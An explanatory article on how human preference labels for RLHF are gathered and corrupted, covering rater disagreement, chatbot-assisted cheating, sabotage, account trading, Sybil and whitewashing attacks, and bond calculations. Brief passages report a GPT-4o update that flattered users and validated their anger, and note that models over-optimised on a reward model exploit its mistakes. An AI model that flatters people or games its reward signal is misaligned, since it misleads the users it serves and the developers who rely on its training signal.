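# Strategic manipulation and quality control of human preference labels for AI training

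## What are preference labels, and who supplies them?

A preference label is a person's recorded judgement that one output of an AI model is better than another, or a thumbs up or down on a single output. Companies that build chatbots collect these labels in bulk and train their models on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who supply the labels are called raters, and the accounts a developer collects labels from make up its rater pool. Some raters are paid contractors, while others are users of a product or visitors to a website who vote out of curiosity.

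Developers collect preference labels mainly for tasks with no right answer to check against, so they usually cannot tell whether a given label is good. This makes it easier for raters to rush, cheat for pay, or try to push a model in some direction. Consumer review sites had much the same problem years earlier, and many of the defences come from those sites.

### From a click to a trained model

Suppose a rater sees the prompt "Explain to a child why the sky is blue" and two answers. Answer A is short and accurate, while answer B is longer and warmer but gets a detail wrong. The rater clicks A. The developer stores the prompt, both answers and the choice, often with a grade for how much better A is.

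The classic account of the next steps is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained its GPT-3 model to imitate answers written by people, using about 13,000 prompts. Raters then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so one person could add 36 labels in one sitting, all reflecting the same taste or the same mistake.

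OpenAI next fitted a reward model to these comparisons: a second, smaller network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. The link between scores and clicks is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

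Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the percentage.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to calculate the score gap from the raters' choices. If 100 raters compare A with B and 73 choose A, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. If ten of those 73 had chosen B instead, the gap would be ln(63/37), or about 0.53, so changing ten labels in a hundred would cut the gap by nearly half. In practice, a pair gets a handful of raters at most, and the reward model makes up for the missing labels by generalising from other pairs, so a false label can also shift the scores of answers that no rater saw. Labels have the most effect when the model gives them a low probability. When the model already scores A 1 higher than B, the usual training rule gives another choice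 of A a weight of 0.27 and a choice of B a weight of 0.73.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model trained too hard to raise its score ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the raters influenced it only through the reward model. With a team of only about 40 raters, OpenAI produced a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

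A later method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption but scores each answer by how much more likely the model being trained is to write it than a frozen copy of its starting version is.

### Who the raters are, and how anyone knows

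Labels come from four main places, and the checks on identity differ a good deal between them.

**Contractors hired through vendors** face the most vetting. Ouyang and colleagues recruited their team through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and gave applicants a screening test. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), one soft cutoff was 75% agreement with the researchers' judgements, and the researchers also graded each applicant's sample answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI was therefore choosing raters partly because they tended to agree with its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

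A research team can get to know forty people in a shared chat room. Three years later, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA obtained about 40,000 labelled comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, found and managed the raters, who needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. In such an arrangement, the developer relies on the vendor to know who the raters are. The vendor may also affect the labels. Scale AI's raters tended to give firm verdicts, while Translated's tended to hedge, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the vendors' training of raters or to easier prompts in the multilingual set. Paying a lot doesn't guarantee usable work either. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, describes a typical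 contract of about $500,000 in which the buyer throws away much of the first batches.

**Workers on open marketplaces**, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, pick up tasks that a buyer posts. The buyer typically sees an account code and a record of past accepted work, while the marketplace keeps the worker's name and payment details. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor quality of early public datasets partly to the use of crowd workers and volunteers with few controls on their work. This group is not clearly separate from the vetted group, since Upwork is itself a marketplace and OpenAI added its own vetting.

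**Product users** press thumbs up or down, or choose between two answers shown side by side. Nobody tests or pays them. They are identified by their product accounts, which were never meant to show whether someone has good judgement. Accounts do make it possible to limit how much data comes from each user. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took no more than 200 prompts from any one user ID, but this cap works only if each person has one ID.

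**Voters on public comparison sites** are the hardest to identify. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site originally required no registration, so its operators had little more than a network address to identify a voter. The site mainly uses the votes to rank models, but its operators have also published vote records that developers can train on. The rankings are commercially important. Lambert reports that in 2026 Arena reached annualised revenue of roughly $100 million within about eight months of launching a testing service for businesses.

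### How often honest raters agree

Two raters clicking at random would agree half the time. Honest raters do better, by a margin that has stayed modest.

Rater agreement figures from before 2025 are dated, but they set expectations for the field. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study of text summaries, raters agreed with one another on 72% of pairs. The researchers' agreement among themselves was not much higher, at about 65% on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, and it reached 95% only where they had discussed the pairs. For InstructGPT, screening did not produce higher agreement. The rate was 72.6% among screened raters and 77.3% among a separate group from the same vendors who had taken no screening test.

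More recent studies report similar agreement rates. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. The students had an hour of training, and their instructions were deliberately vague about what "quality" meant. Two students agreed 59% of the time when "no preference" was a third option, and 81% of the time if "no preference" counts as agreeing with either answer. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among its human raters on 300 pairs.

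If every pair were equally close, an agreement rate of 73% would mean that raters split about 84 to 16 on each pair, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Roughly one label in six would then go against the majority even if every rater were honest. This disagreement also limits how accurately reward models can predict raters' choices. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time.

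Many studies instead report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The version common here penalizes a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" more heavily than one between neighbouring grades. The older *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 for two datasets with several labels per pair. Wang and colleagues report a much higher 0.89, but they collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded the pair if even those three were too far apart. An earlier NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), went from 0.465 to 0.706 on helpfulness, partly through the same best-three rule. Dsouza and Kovatchev went from 0.43 to 0.72 just by dropping the roughly 13% of pairs with the widest disagreement. After this kind of pruning, a high kappa reflects agreement only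 among the remaining labels, and the pruning removes honest disagreement along with bad work.

### Disagreement, error, low effort and misreporting

In the earlier example of two answers about the sky, suppose four raters all click B, the warm one with the wrong detail. The developer's file then holds four identical rows, although the raters had different reasons. Ana notices the mistake but thinks warmth matters more to a child, which is honest disagreement. Ben misses the mistake, which is an error. Carla clicks the longer answer without reading either, which is low effort. Dev thinks A is better but clicks B because he wants chattier models or because somebody pays him to, which is deliberate misreporting.

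They call for different responses. Ben needs clearer instructions, and Carla needs a reason to read. Ana's label is arguably what the developer wanted to buy, so a filter that removes her along with Dev does damage. NVIDIA targeted low effort in particular by banning its raters from using AI tools and requiring a written justification of 10 to 50 words for each choice.

Even honest labels can be unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and answer differently when asked again. A diligent rater with no opinion therefore gives a nearly random label. Raters also interpret questions differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. Dsouza and Kovatchev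 found similar inconsistency when their students rated the same answers once singly and once in pairs. The students' own choices matched across the two formats only 60% of the time, and most pairs that provoked strong disagreement in one format did not in the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that such noise skews the results rather than cancelling out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They worry mostly about value-laden questions, and grant that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably do reflect stable preferences. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2020 that leaving out raters with poorer agreement did not help with summaries, where quality is easier to see.

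### What human labels still do in 2026

Much of the training signal now comes from programs and AI judges rather than people. A program can check a mathematical answer or run code against tests. It can also verify that a response follows an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase", which yields a preference pair at no labelling cost. For open-ended writing, developers increasingly use an AI judge, often with a rubric that lists what a good answer to the prompt should contain. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, an overall score and code checks into one reward. It uses human preferences only for a small sanity check by three non-expert annotators.

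AI judges also agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP*, they agreed more than 90% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev saw a similar pattern and suspect that it may reflect shared bias and a lack of diversity among the models. If so, the higher agreement doesn't show that AI judges are more accurate.

Some human labels are now used at an earlier stage, to check or guide the AI systems that judge responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) measures AI annotation methods by how well they match a set of human "gold" labels. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) starts with labelled preference pairs, has a model draft five candidate rubrics for each pair, and keeps those that consistently support the original label. An AI judge then applies the rubrics during training. If the original label was false, it would presumably pass this check as easily as a true one and become a written rule.

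Wang and colleagues argue that people are still necessary. They note that no automatic checker exists for creativity, pace or plot in a story, that AI judges favour answers resembling their own, and that the leading laboratories were still hiring human specialists in 2025. The laboratories' own documents partly support this. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes workers from data work platforms who help with "preference selection", alongside synthetic data generated by other models. Google's (2026) EU disclosure for Gemini and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both list human-preference data among the post-training material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists product users' interactions, synthetic data and data made by vendors and professionals, but doesn't mention preference labels as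 such.

None of these documents gives the proportions, so the current share of human and AI-generated labels at the leading laboratories is unknown. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* of December 2025 marks Google as "not disclosed" even on which methods, such as human annotation, it uses to acquire data.

A small share can still matter, because a signal's influence depends on the weight a developer gives it as well as its volume. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, confirms that the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to shape its models. That month it released an update that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added the thumbs data as an additional reward signal. The company believed that this and other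 changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. This could happen without users misreporting their preferences, since they sometimes do prefer to hear that they are right. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update because its trials with users, measured partly by thumbs feedback and side-by-side preferences, had gone well.

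## Why do raters misreport, and what has been found?

Users who pressed thumbs up on flattering answers were probably reporting what they liked. Other raters gain something by giving a label that doesn't match their judgement, or by never forming a judgement. A developer needs to know what these raters gain, because a rater who wants to finish early produces different patterns in the data from one who wants to change the model.

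### What raters gain, and how it shows in the labels

The simplest reason to misreport is to save effort. Reading two long answers takes minutes, while clicking takes a second. Random clicks pull every comparison towards an even split. If 73 of 100 raters would honestly choose answer A, but 20 of the 100 click at random instead, A's expected share falls to about 68%. Always choosing the left-hand answer has the same effect if the developer shuffles the positions. Always choosing the longer answer does more harm, because those labels consistently favour length and the reward model learns to favour it too.

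*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers because of inattentiveness and poor overall quality. All 41 still had to be paid, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. The same number from local students cost $68.75.

Raters paid per task have another reason to hurry, because finishing sooner lets them start the next paid task. Raters paid by the hour have less reason to rush but more reason to look busy. Raters who rush also contribute a larger share of the dataset. If nine careful raters each finish 12 comparisons an hour and a tenth finishes 60, the tenth supplies more than a third of the labels. Very short completion times reveal some of these raters, but others can hide their haste by waiting before they submit.

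Some raters misreport their identity rather than their opinions. They borrow or buy an account to get work that a platform wouldn't offer them, or would pay them less for. Their labels may be good, but they may not have the nationality or expertise listed on the profile. If several people share an account, its labeling standards may change from one shift to the next. The same mistakes may also appear across many accounts if one manager runs them all.

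A rater who wants to promote a product or a view has the most reason to avoid detection. Such a rater would do best to label almost all pairs honestly and lie only on the few that matter, which keeps their average agreement with other raters high. The motive is clear on a site like Arena, where rankings are worth money. The contractors in the cases below describe shortcuts and, in one case, sabotage, but none describes this kind of selective lying.

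Resentful raters who want to hit back at an employer can produce nearly the opposite pattern by picking the worse answer every time. Twenty such raters in the earlier hundred would cut A's share from 73 to about 64, twice the drop that twenty random clickers would cause. They would also be easy to find, since they would disagree with nearly everybody on easy pairs, and a developer could flip their labels and use them. Mixing sabotage with random clicking makes the pattern fainter.

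### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

The best-known case comes from a June 2025 investigation by the business magazine Inc., based on internal documents from Scale AI. Landymore recounts the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Scale was supposed to staff "Bulba Experts", a programme to help train Google's AI systems, with specialists in relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam: gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", meaning explanations that a chatbot had written.

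Former contractors said many of the spammers were still paid because Scale had too few people to catch them. Some who were caught came back using a VPN to hide their location. A former queue manager at Remotasks, one of Scale's platforms, told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees but that nobody checked whether contributors had them. The manager also recalled that the team that assigned contributors sent "800 spammers", who spammed every task in the queue.

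In memos, Scale told staff to reject or remove contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. It also advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect chatbot-written text. Country bans are a blunt measure because they remove honest workers along with spammers and miss spammers who can fake their location.

Scale disputed the story. Its spokesperson, whom ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) identifies as Joe Osborne, said that it contained many inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The claim about safeguards could be true even if the contractors' accounts are accurate, since Scale could have paid for spam and then deleted it. Inc. only raised the question of whether Google had received muddied data. The case is good evidence that weak vetting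 attracts people who submit rubbish for pay, but weaker evidence about preference labels, because most of the spam Landymore describes was writing and the account gives no figure for how much of it got through.

### Contractors removed from OpenAI projects

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes a more recent case that is closer to preference labelling, since some of the contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's answers to real users. It draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said that people had lost the work for using AI, and one called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". One admitted to using a chatbot and shared what they presented as a termination letter,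 which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

Other contractors check this work for AI use, which their instructions show is hard to detect. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation, or run AI detectors such as GPTZero, which the instructions describe as unreliable. They look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast completion, and judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue. They must not tell a rater why they suspect AI, since that would help the rater hide it next time. As a result, an honest rater who writes in a stiff or repetitive style can't answer an accusation, because they aren't told the reasons for it.

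Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, a company that recruits contractors for AI developers. Mercor replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* notes that the 404 Media story included no detailed public reply from OpenAI.

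Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies and described deliberate sabotage. This person sometimes chose at random without paying attention and sometimes purposely chose the worst output. They doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too, but told Cox that it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse". This is one anonymous person's account, and Cox doesn't connect the sabotage to OpenAI in particular. Still, it shows that resentment is a real motive and that one rater can alternate between low effort and malice, so a developer can't always classify people as one or the other.

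### How many raters use chatbots

Examples of chatbot use are easier to find than reliable counts. In 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Veselovsky and colleagues produced the estimate that first drew attention to the problem. Equity Mates' *the people paid to train ai are outsourcing their work to ai* gives their range as 33% to 46% of the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites the same research for a range of 30–40% of crowdworkers producing text. It also cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform for research, said they had used a language model for open-ended questions. Self-reports probably miss some people who don't want to admit using one.

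Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed chatbot use. This figure counts researchers who saw at least one case, so it is weak evidence of how many workers cheat. It also depends on who was looking, and was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. To spot chatbot use, the researchers relied mostly on style, such as AI-like phrasing, and on unusually fast completion. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of this survey.

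Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and colleagues checked about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies and flagged fewer than 1% as probably not written by a human. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, they flagged about 16% of 400 responses. Their detector had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by chatbots and 124 completed by people. Although it made no mistakes on the 124 human surveys, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.4%, so some or all of the responses behind the sub-1% figure might have been written by people.

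Prolific funded the study and has an obvious interest in the result. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could complete surveys undetected, declined to collaborate and told Retraction Watch that nobody outside the company can check the detector. Gordon's team also recruited people with high approval ratings. The result may still be consistent with the finding that 34% admitted using a model, because Gordon was mainly looking for software that takes a survey in a person's place, while Zhang and colleagues asked about getting help with answers. The flagged responses were also poor, worse than those that real chatbots gave in a comparison test, which led Gordon to suspect old-fashioned scripts.

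Together, the figures suggest that many people on open platforms use chatbots to help with writing tasks, and that full automation was still uncommon on the better-run platforms in early 2026. They don't measure how common either is for preference labels, which may take only a click.

AI trainers who use chatbots to do their work describe coming to it in different ways. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("'Inbreeding' in artificial intelligence") retells New Scientist's interviews with trainers under false names. "Alice" felt no guilt and said that only careless people get caught, since anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. "Carol" was terrified of losing her income, so she began asking a model to check her work against the guidelines, then found it easier to put everything through one. "Bob" used AI against the rules and was later promoted to a job catching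 others who did. His team had a monitoring tool that took screenshots at random moments, which sometimes showed ChatGPT open in another tab.

Seeing a language model's suggestion can change the label a rater gives. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, a model's suggestions shifted people's labels towards the model's own distribution without saving time. This happened even though the annotators, recruited through Prolific, had approval ratings of at least 95%.

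### Why a copied preference is harder to spot than copied text

According to *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025), existing detectors of LLM-generated text mostly rely on differences in writing style. They compare the hundreds of small wording choices in a paragraph with those typical of language models. A preference label contains no wording to compare, so a click on A looks the same whether the rater read carefully, chose at random or used a chatbot.

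Detecting a rater who copies a chatbot's choices takes evidence from many labels. Suppose an honest rater would agree with a certain chatbot on 75% of pairs, and a cheat copies it every time. One agreement is only a third more likely from the cheat. Twenty agreements in a row are about 315 times more likely, but about three in a pool of 1,000 honest raters would produce such a run by luck. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows which chatbot the cheat uses. A rater who copies only the difficult third of the pairs, or switches between chatbots, is much harder to detect.

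Ordinary quality checks may even favour raters who copy a chatbot's answers. A good chatbot usually agrees with sensible people on clear cases, so copied labels can pass tests that catch random clicking, and on some tasks they may be more accurate than the rater's own. But the developer loses the independent human opinion it was paying for, and if many raters consult the same model, its biases look like agreement between people in the data.

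NVIDIA requires raters to write a reason for each choice, which gives reviewers some text to inspect, but the reasons are short and a chatbot can write them too. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data* proposes scoring workers on the information their labels add beyond what a language model already provides. The method's guarantees are strongest against simple cheating. It may need many verified answers to handle a rater who does the work, looks at the result and only then decides whether to cheat.

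### The trade in rater accounts

All of these checks apply to an account, which may be used by someone other than its registered owner. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups and found a market in accounts for Outlier, another Scale platform, and for similar companies. Outlier bases pay on the going rate in each country, so a European or North American account is worth more than a Kenyan or Indian one. Some workers buy such an account, while others work on someone else's and split the wages.

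Opening a false account takes a local accomplice. "Felix", who had a Kenyan number, asked a reporter posing as a Spanish resident for a name, address and phone number. He connected through a residential proxy, which routes traffic through an ordinary home connection and is harder to recognise than a commercial VPN. Outlier sent its confirmation code to the Spanish phone and asked for photo identification, and the reporter stopped there. Felix claimed to get ten false accounts a day ready for work, in a group with about 1,000 members.

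The reporters also tried to buy an account. A seller asked $70 for one that supposedly paid $35 an hour. Once he had the money, he asked for another $30, then $50 more, and never handed over the account. Renting accounts looked more like a working business. When the reporters advertised 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work, six people from Kenya responded. One said the owner of a Canadian account already paid him 50%.

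That worker, "Victor", also said that avoiding suspension was "all about quality of the work submitted". If he is right, people who rent accounts have a reason to label carefully, since a ban would lose them the account. They may still lack the expertise or local knowledge shown on the profile. Another contact offered a team in Kenya for maths, physics and chemistry accounts, and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

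These claims come from people trying to make a sale, at least one of whom was running a scam, so they can't show how many labels come from traded accounts. Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters alerted it. The leading AI training companies ban reselling accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it deactivates suspicious accounts as necessary, but it didn't directly say whether it could be certain that the person who signed up was doing the work. A check at sign-up can't establish that, because the real owner can pass it and then hand over the password. Banned raters can also use traded accounts to return.

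### What working conditions contribute

Many raters would blame the companies for poor labels. Alice told New Scientist that firms wanting quality data should offer quality contracts, instead of paying badly and ending projects without warning. For its report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union Communications Workers of America worked with the advocacy group TechEquity to survey 160 US data workers and interview 15. The median wage was $15 an hour. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. The union campaigns for these workers and so has an interest in the findings, but others report similar complaints.

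Time limits are the condition most likely to damage labels directly. Just reading two 400-word answers at a normal pace takes over three minutes, without time to think or check facts. Even an honest rater with a two-minute limit has to skim. More than half of the surveyed workers who had an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short for accurate work. bianet, a Turkish news site, describes a contractor, "Victoria", whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task while the platform withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Under that rule, checking one more fact could cost a rater the whole fee. As early as May 2023, according to Slashdot, a contract worker at Appen, another labelling company, wrote to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Google's Bard chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous".

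Unclear criteria cause honest error more than misreporting. In the union's survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Better pay doesn't necessarily fix this. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* describes an OpenAI project that reportedly pays over $50 an hour. A reviewer on the project said the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. Two careful raters who follow different versions of a guideline will disagree, and one of them may look careless in the data.

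The union's report also criticises unpaid training, which has a less direct effect. Raters who are not paid to study the instructions have a reason to skim them, and then to rush the paid tasks to make up for the lost time.

Sudden removal punishes cheating, but raters who fear it may stop reporting their own opinion and choose whatever they expect a reviewer to accept. Victoria's colleagues worried openly that one poorly rated task could end their contract. Removal without explanation also gives raters less reason to protect a good record, because they may lose the job next week whatever they do. Another of bianet's interviewees had worked for two years on a team of 30 that learned by email that the project was over.

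Raters also have reasons for resentment beyond pay. In the union's survey, 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. According to Slashdot's summary of WIRED's reporting, internal documents suggest that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, was using human raters to train a system to rate answers automatically. Raters who believe this don't necessarily sabotage their work, and only Cox's fourth contractor admits to doing so.

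The evidence linking these conditions to bad labels is mostly testimony. Neither the union nor the journalists compared labels from the same raters under short and long time limits, or before and after a pay cut. There is still a strong case that short limits cause bad labels, because nobody can judge an answer they had no time to read. Low pay and insecurity probably encourage chatbot use, as Alice and Carol say, but both were explaining their own rule-breaking. Working conditions also can't explain all the bad labels in the Scale case, where former staff describe people who submitted gibberish because nobody was checking.

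## What can a rater with many or disposable accounts do?

Some of the spammers whom Scale AI removed from its work for Google came back using a VPN. This is whitewashing, which means dropping an account with a bad record and returning as a newcomer. A rater needs only one account at a time to do this, as long as it is a disposable identity, one that its owner can easily abandon and replace. A rater who runs many accounts at once gets extra votes. One person's use of many accounts that the system takes for different people is usually called a Sybil attack, a name that comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a Microsoft Research paper on computer networks.

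Whitewashing weakens punishment, while a Sybil attack weakens redundancy, the practice of asking several people the same question so that the others can outvote a bad answer. A platform can be much more vulnerable to one than to the other. Arena, for example, doesn't pay its voters, so it has little to punish them with, but it still has good reason to worry about one visitor voting fifty times.

Some workers keep spare accounts for a more innocent reason, in case one is suspended. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes this practice in its summary of The Verge's interviews with more than two dozen annotators.

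### Why newcomers pay when names are free

The standard analysis of whitewashing is Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), which draws on the early internet's auction sites, game servers and support groups. In one of its examples, a woman pretended to have an eating disorder to gain sympathy in a chat group. When the group found out, she moved to one for survivors of sexual abuse, and after being banned there, she joined a third.

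In the model, players are paired at random each round, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma because defecting always earns a player one point more, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves permanently and the same number arrives. Everyone can look up the full record of every name, but nobody can see who is behind it. Players also occasionally make mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key.

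If players can't change their names, nearly everyone stays honest under a simple rule, which is to cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 point now but loses 2 in the next round, so cheating is worthwhile only for someone about to leave. As mistakes become rarer, the average payoff approaches 1, the most the players could get.

If new names are free, a player who cheats can take one before the others punish them and look like any other newcomer. As long as the others cooperate with newcomers, cheating is the better choice every time. The players could threaten to stop cooperating with everybody as soon as anyone defects, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone, and in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. The remaining option is to make a new name worth less than an old one in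 good standing, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues". Veterans sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway, and a newcomer who accepts this becomes a veteran in the next round.

The dues have to cancel the 1 point that cheating gains. If α = 0.1, players stay for ten rounds on average. A cheat who returns as a newcomer has a 90% chance of meeting a veteran, and if the veteran collects dues, the cheat gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. The other 10% of the time, the cheat meets a fellow newcomer and misses the chance to collect dues, a loss of 1. The average loss is 1.9 points, or 1.71 after allowing for the 10% chance that the cheat has already left the game. Veterans therefore need to collect dues in 1/1.71, or about 58%, of their meetings with newcomers.

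In any round, about 9% of players are veterans facing a newcomer (0.9 × 0.1), and 58% of those defect, which is 5.3% of all players. Each defection lowers the players' combined payoff by one point, so the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.947. In general, the average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), so it falls further with faster turnover, reaching 0.857 at α = 0.25.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better, given a large population, rare mistakes and α below 0.3. Any arrangement that deters cheats from starting again has to leave newcomers worse off than veterans, and the least wasteful way to do that is to give veterans what newcomers lose. Restricting newcomers to low-stakes dealings also deters cheats, but then nobody gains what the newcomers lose. Even under the best arrangement, most of the newcomers who bear these losses have done nothing wrong, and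 those who leave early recover none of what they lost.

### Fees and unreplaceable names

An entry fee for each new name serves the same purpose as dues, but it works badly when some players are much richer than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, each unit of the fee matters a hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones. Cheating gains a player 1 point, so the fee has to exceed 100 units to deter a wealthy player from cheating and rejoining under a new name. With α = 0.1, a poor player can expect at most 10 points from the whole game and wouldn't pay that much to join. A fee low enough for poor players to accept wouldn't deter wealthy ones from cheating.

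Their preferred remedy is a pseudonym that an intermediary issues only once to each person, without learning whose it is. This relies on a blind signature, which they explain with an analogy to carbon paper. The player writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has never asked before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, so the player can then show a pseudonym that the intermediary has certified but never seen. In software, multiplying the pseudonym by a random number hides it from the intermediary, as the envelope does in the analogy.

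Players can then distrust anyone without a certified name, and someone with a ruined name can't get another. Cooperation returns to 1 without a fee that would exclude poor players. An intermediary could still guess who owns a name if it first appears just after a request, so careful players would wait before using theirs.

A person could also collect several certificates by borrowing other people's identities. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs. The trade in rater accounts suggests that they were too optimistic, at least when lenders are paid, and so does evidence from other gig work. *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts* (Morris, 2025) describes a market that lets people get around background checks and driving-licence rules. A gig-work specialist told AlgorithmWatch that some couriers and drivers lend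 accounts to friends for free so that people without legal papers can work.

### What a rater must stand to lose

The model's reasoning about when a player will cheat also applies to raters on a labelling platform. To deter cheating, an account in good standing has to be worth more to its owner than a new one, by at least as much as the owner would gain from cheating. The 0.947 figure doesn't estimate how well a rater pool can work, because raters don't play against one another.

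A platform can also require a bond, a deposit that a rater forfeits if the platform finds misconduct. Friedman and Resnick mention bonds only in a footnote. They set them aside because bonds need a central authority to judge misconduct, which people on the open internet often distrust, while entry fees work without one. A labelling platform is already a central authority, since it reviews the work and pays for it, so it can hold back part of a rater's earnings as the bond.

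A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the bond has to be. Suppose a rater who cheats saves time worth $0.50 per task, and the platform catches each cheated task with probability 0.02. The rater cheats on an average of 1/0.02 = 50 tasks before getting caught and gains 50 × $0.50 = $25, so losing the account must cost the rater more than $25. In general, the loss has to exceed the gain per task divided by the probability of detection. With the same gain per task, it must exceed $5 if the platform catches 10% of cheated tasks, and $100 if it catches only 0.5%.

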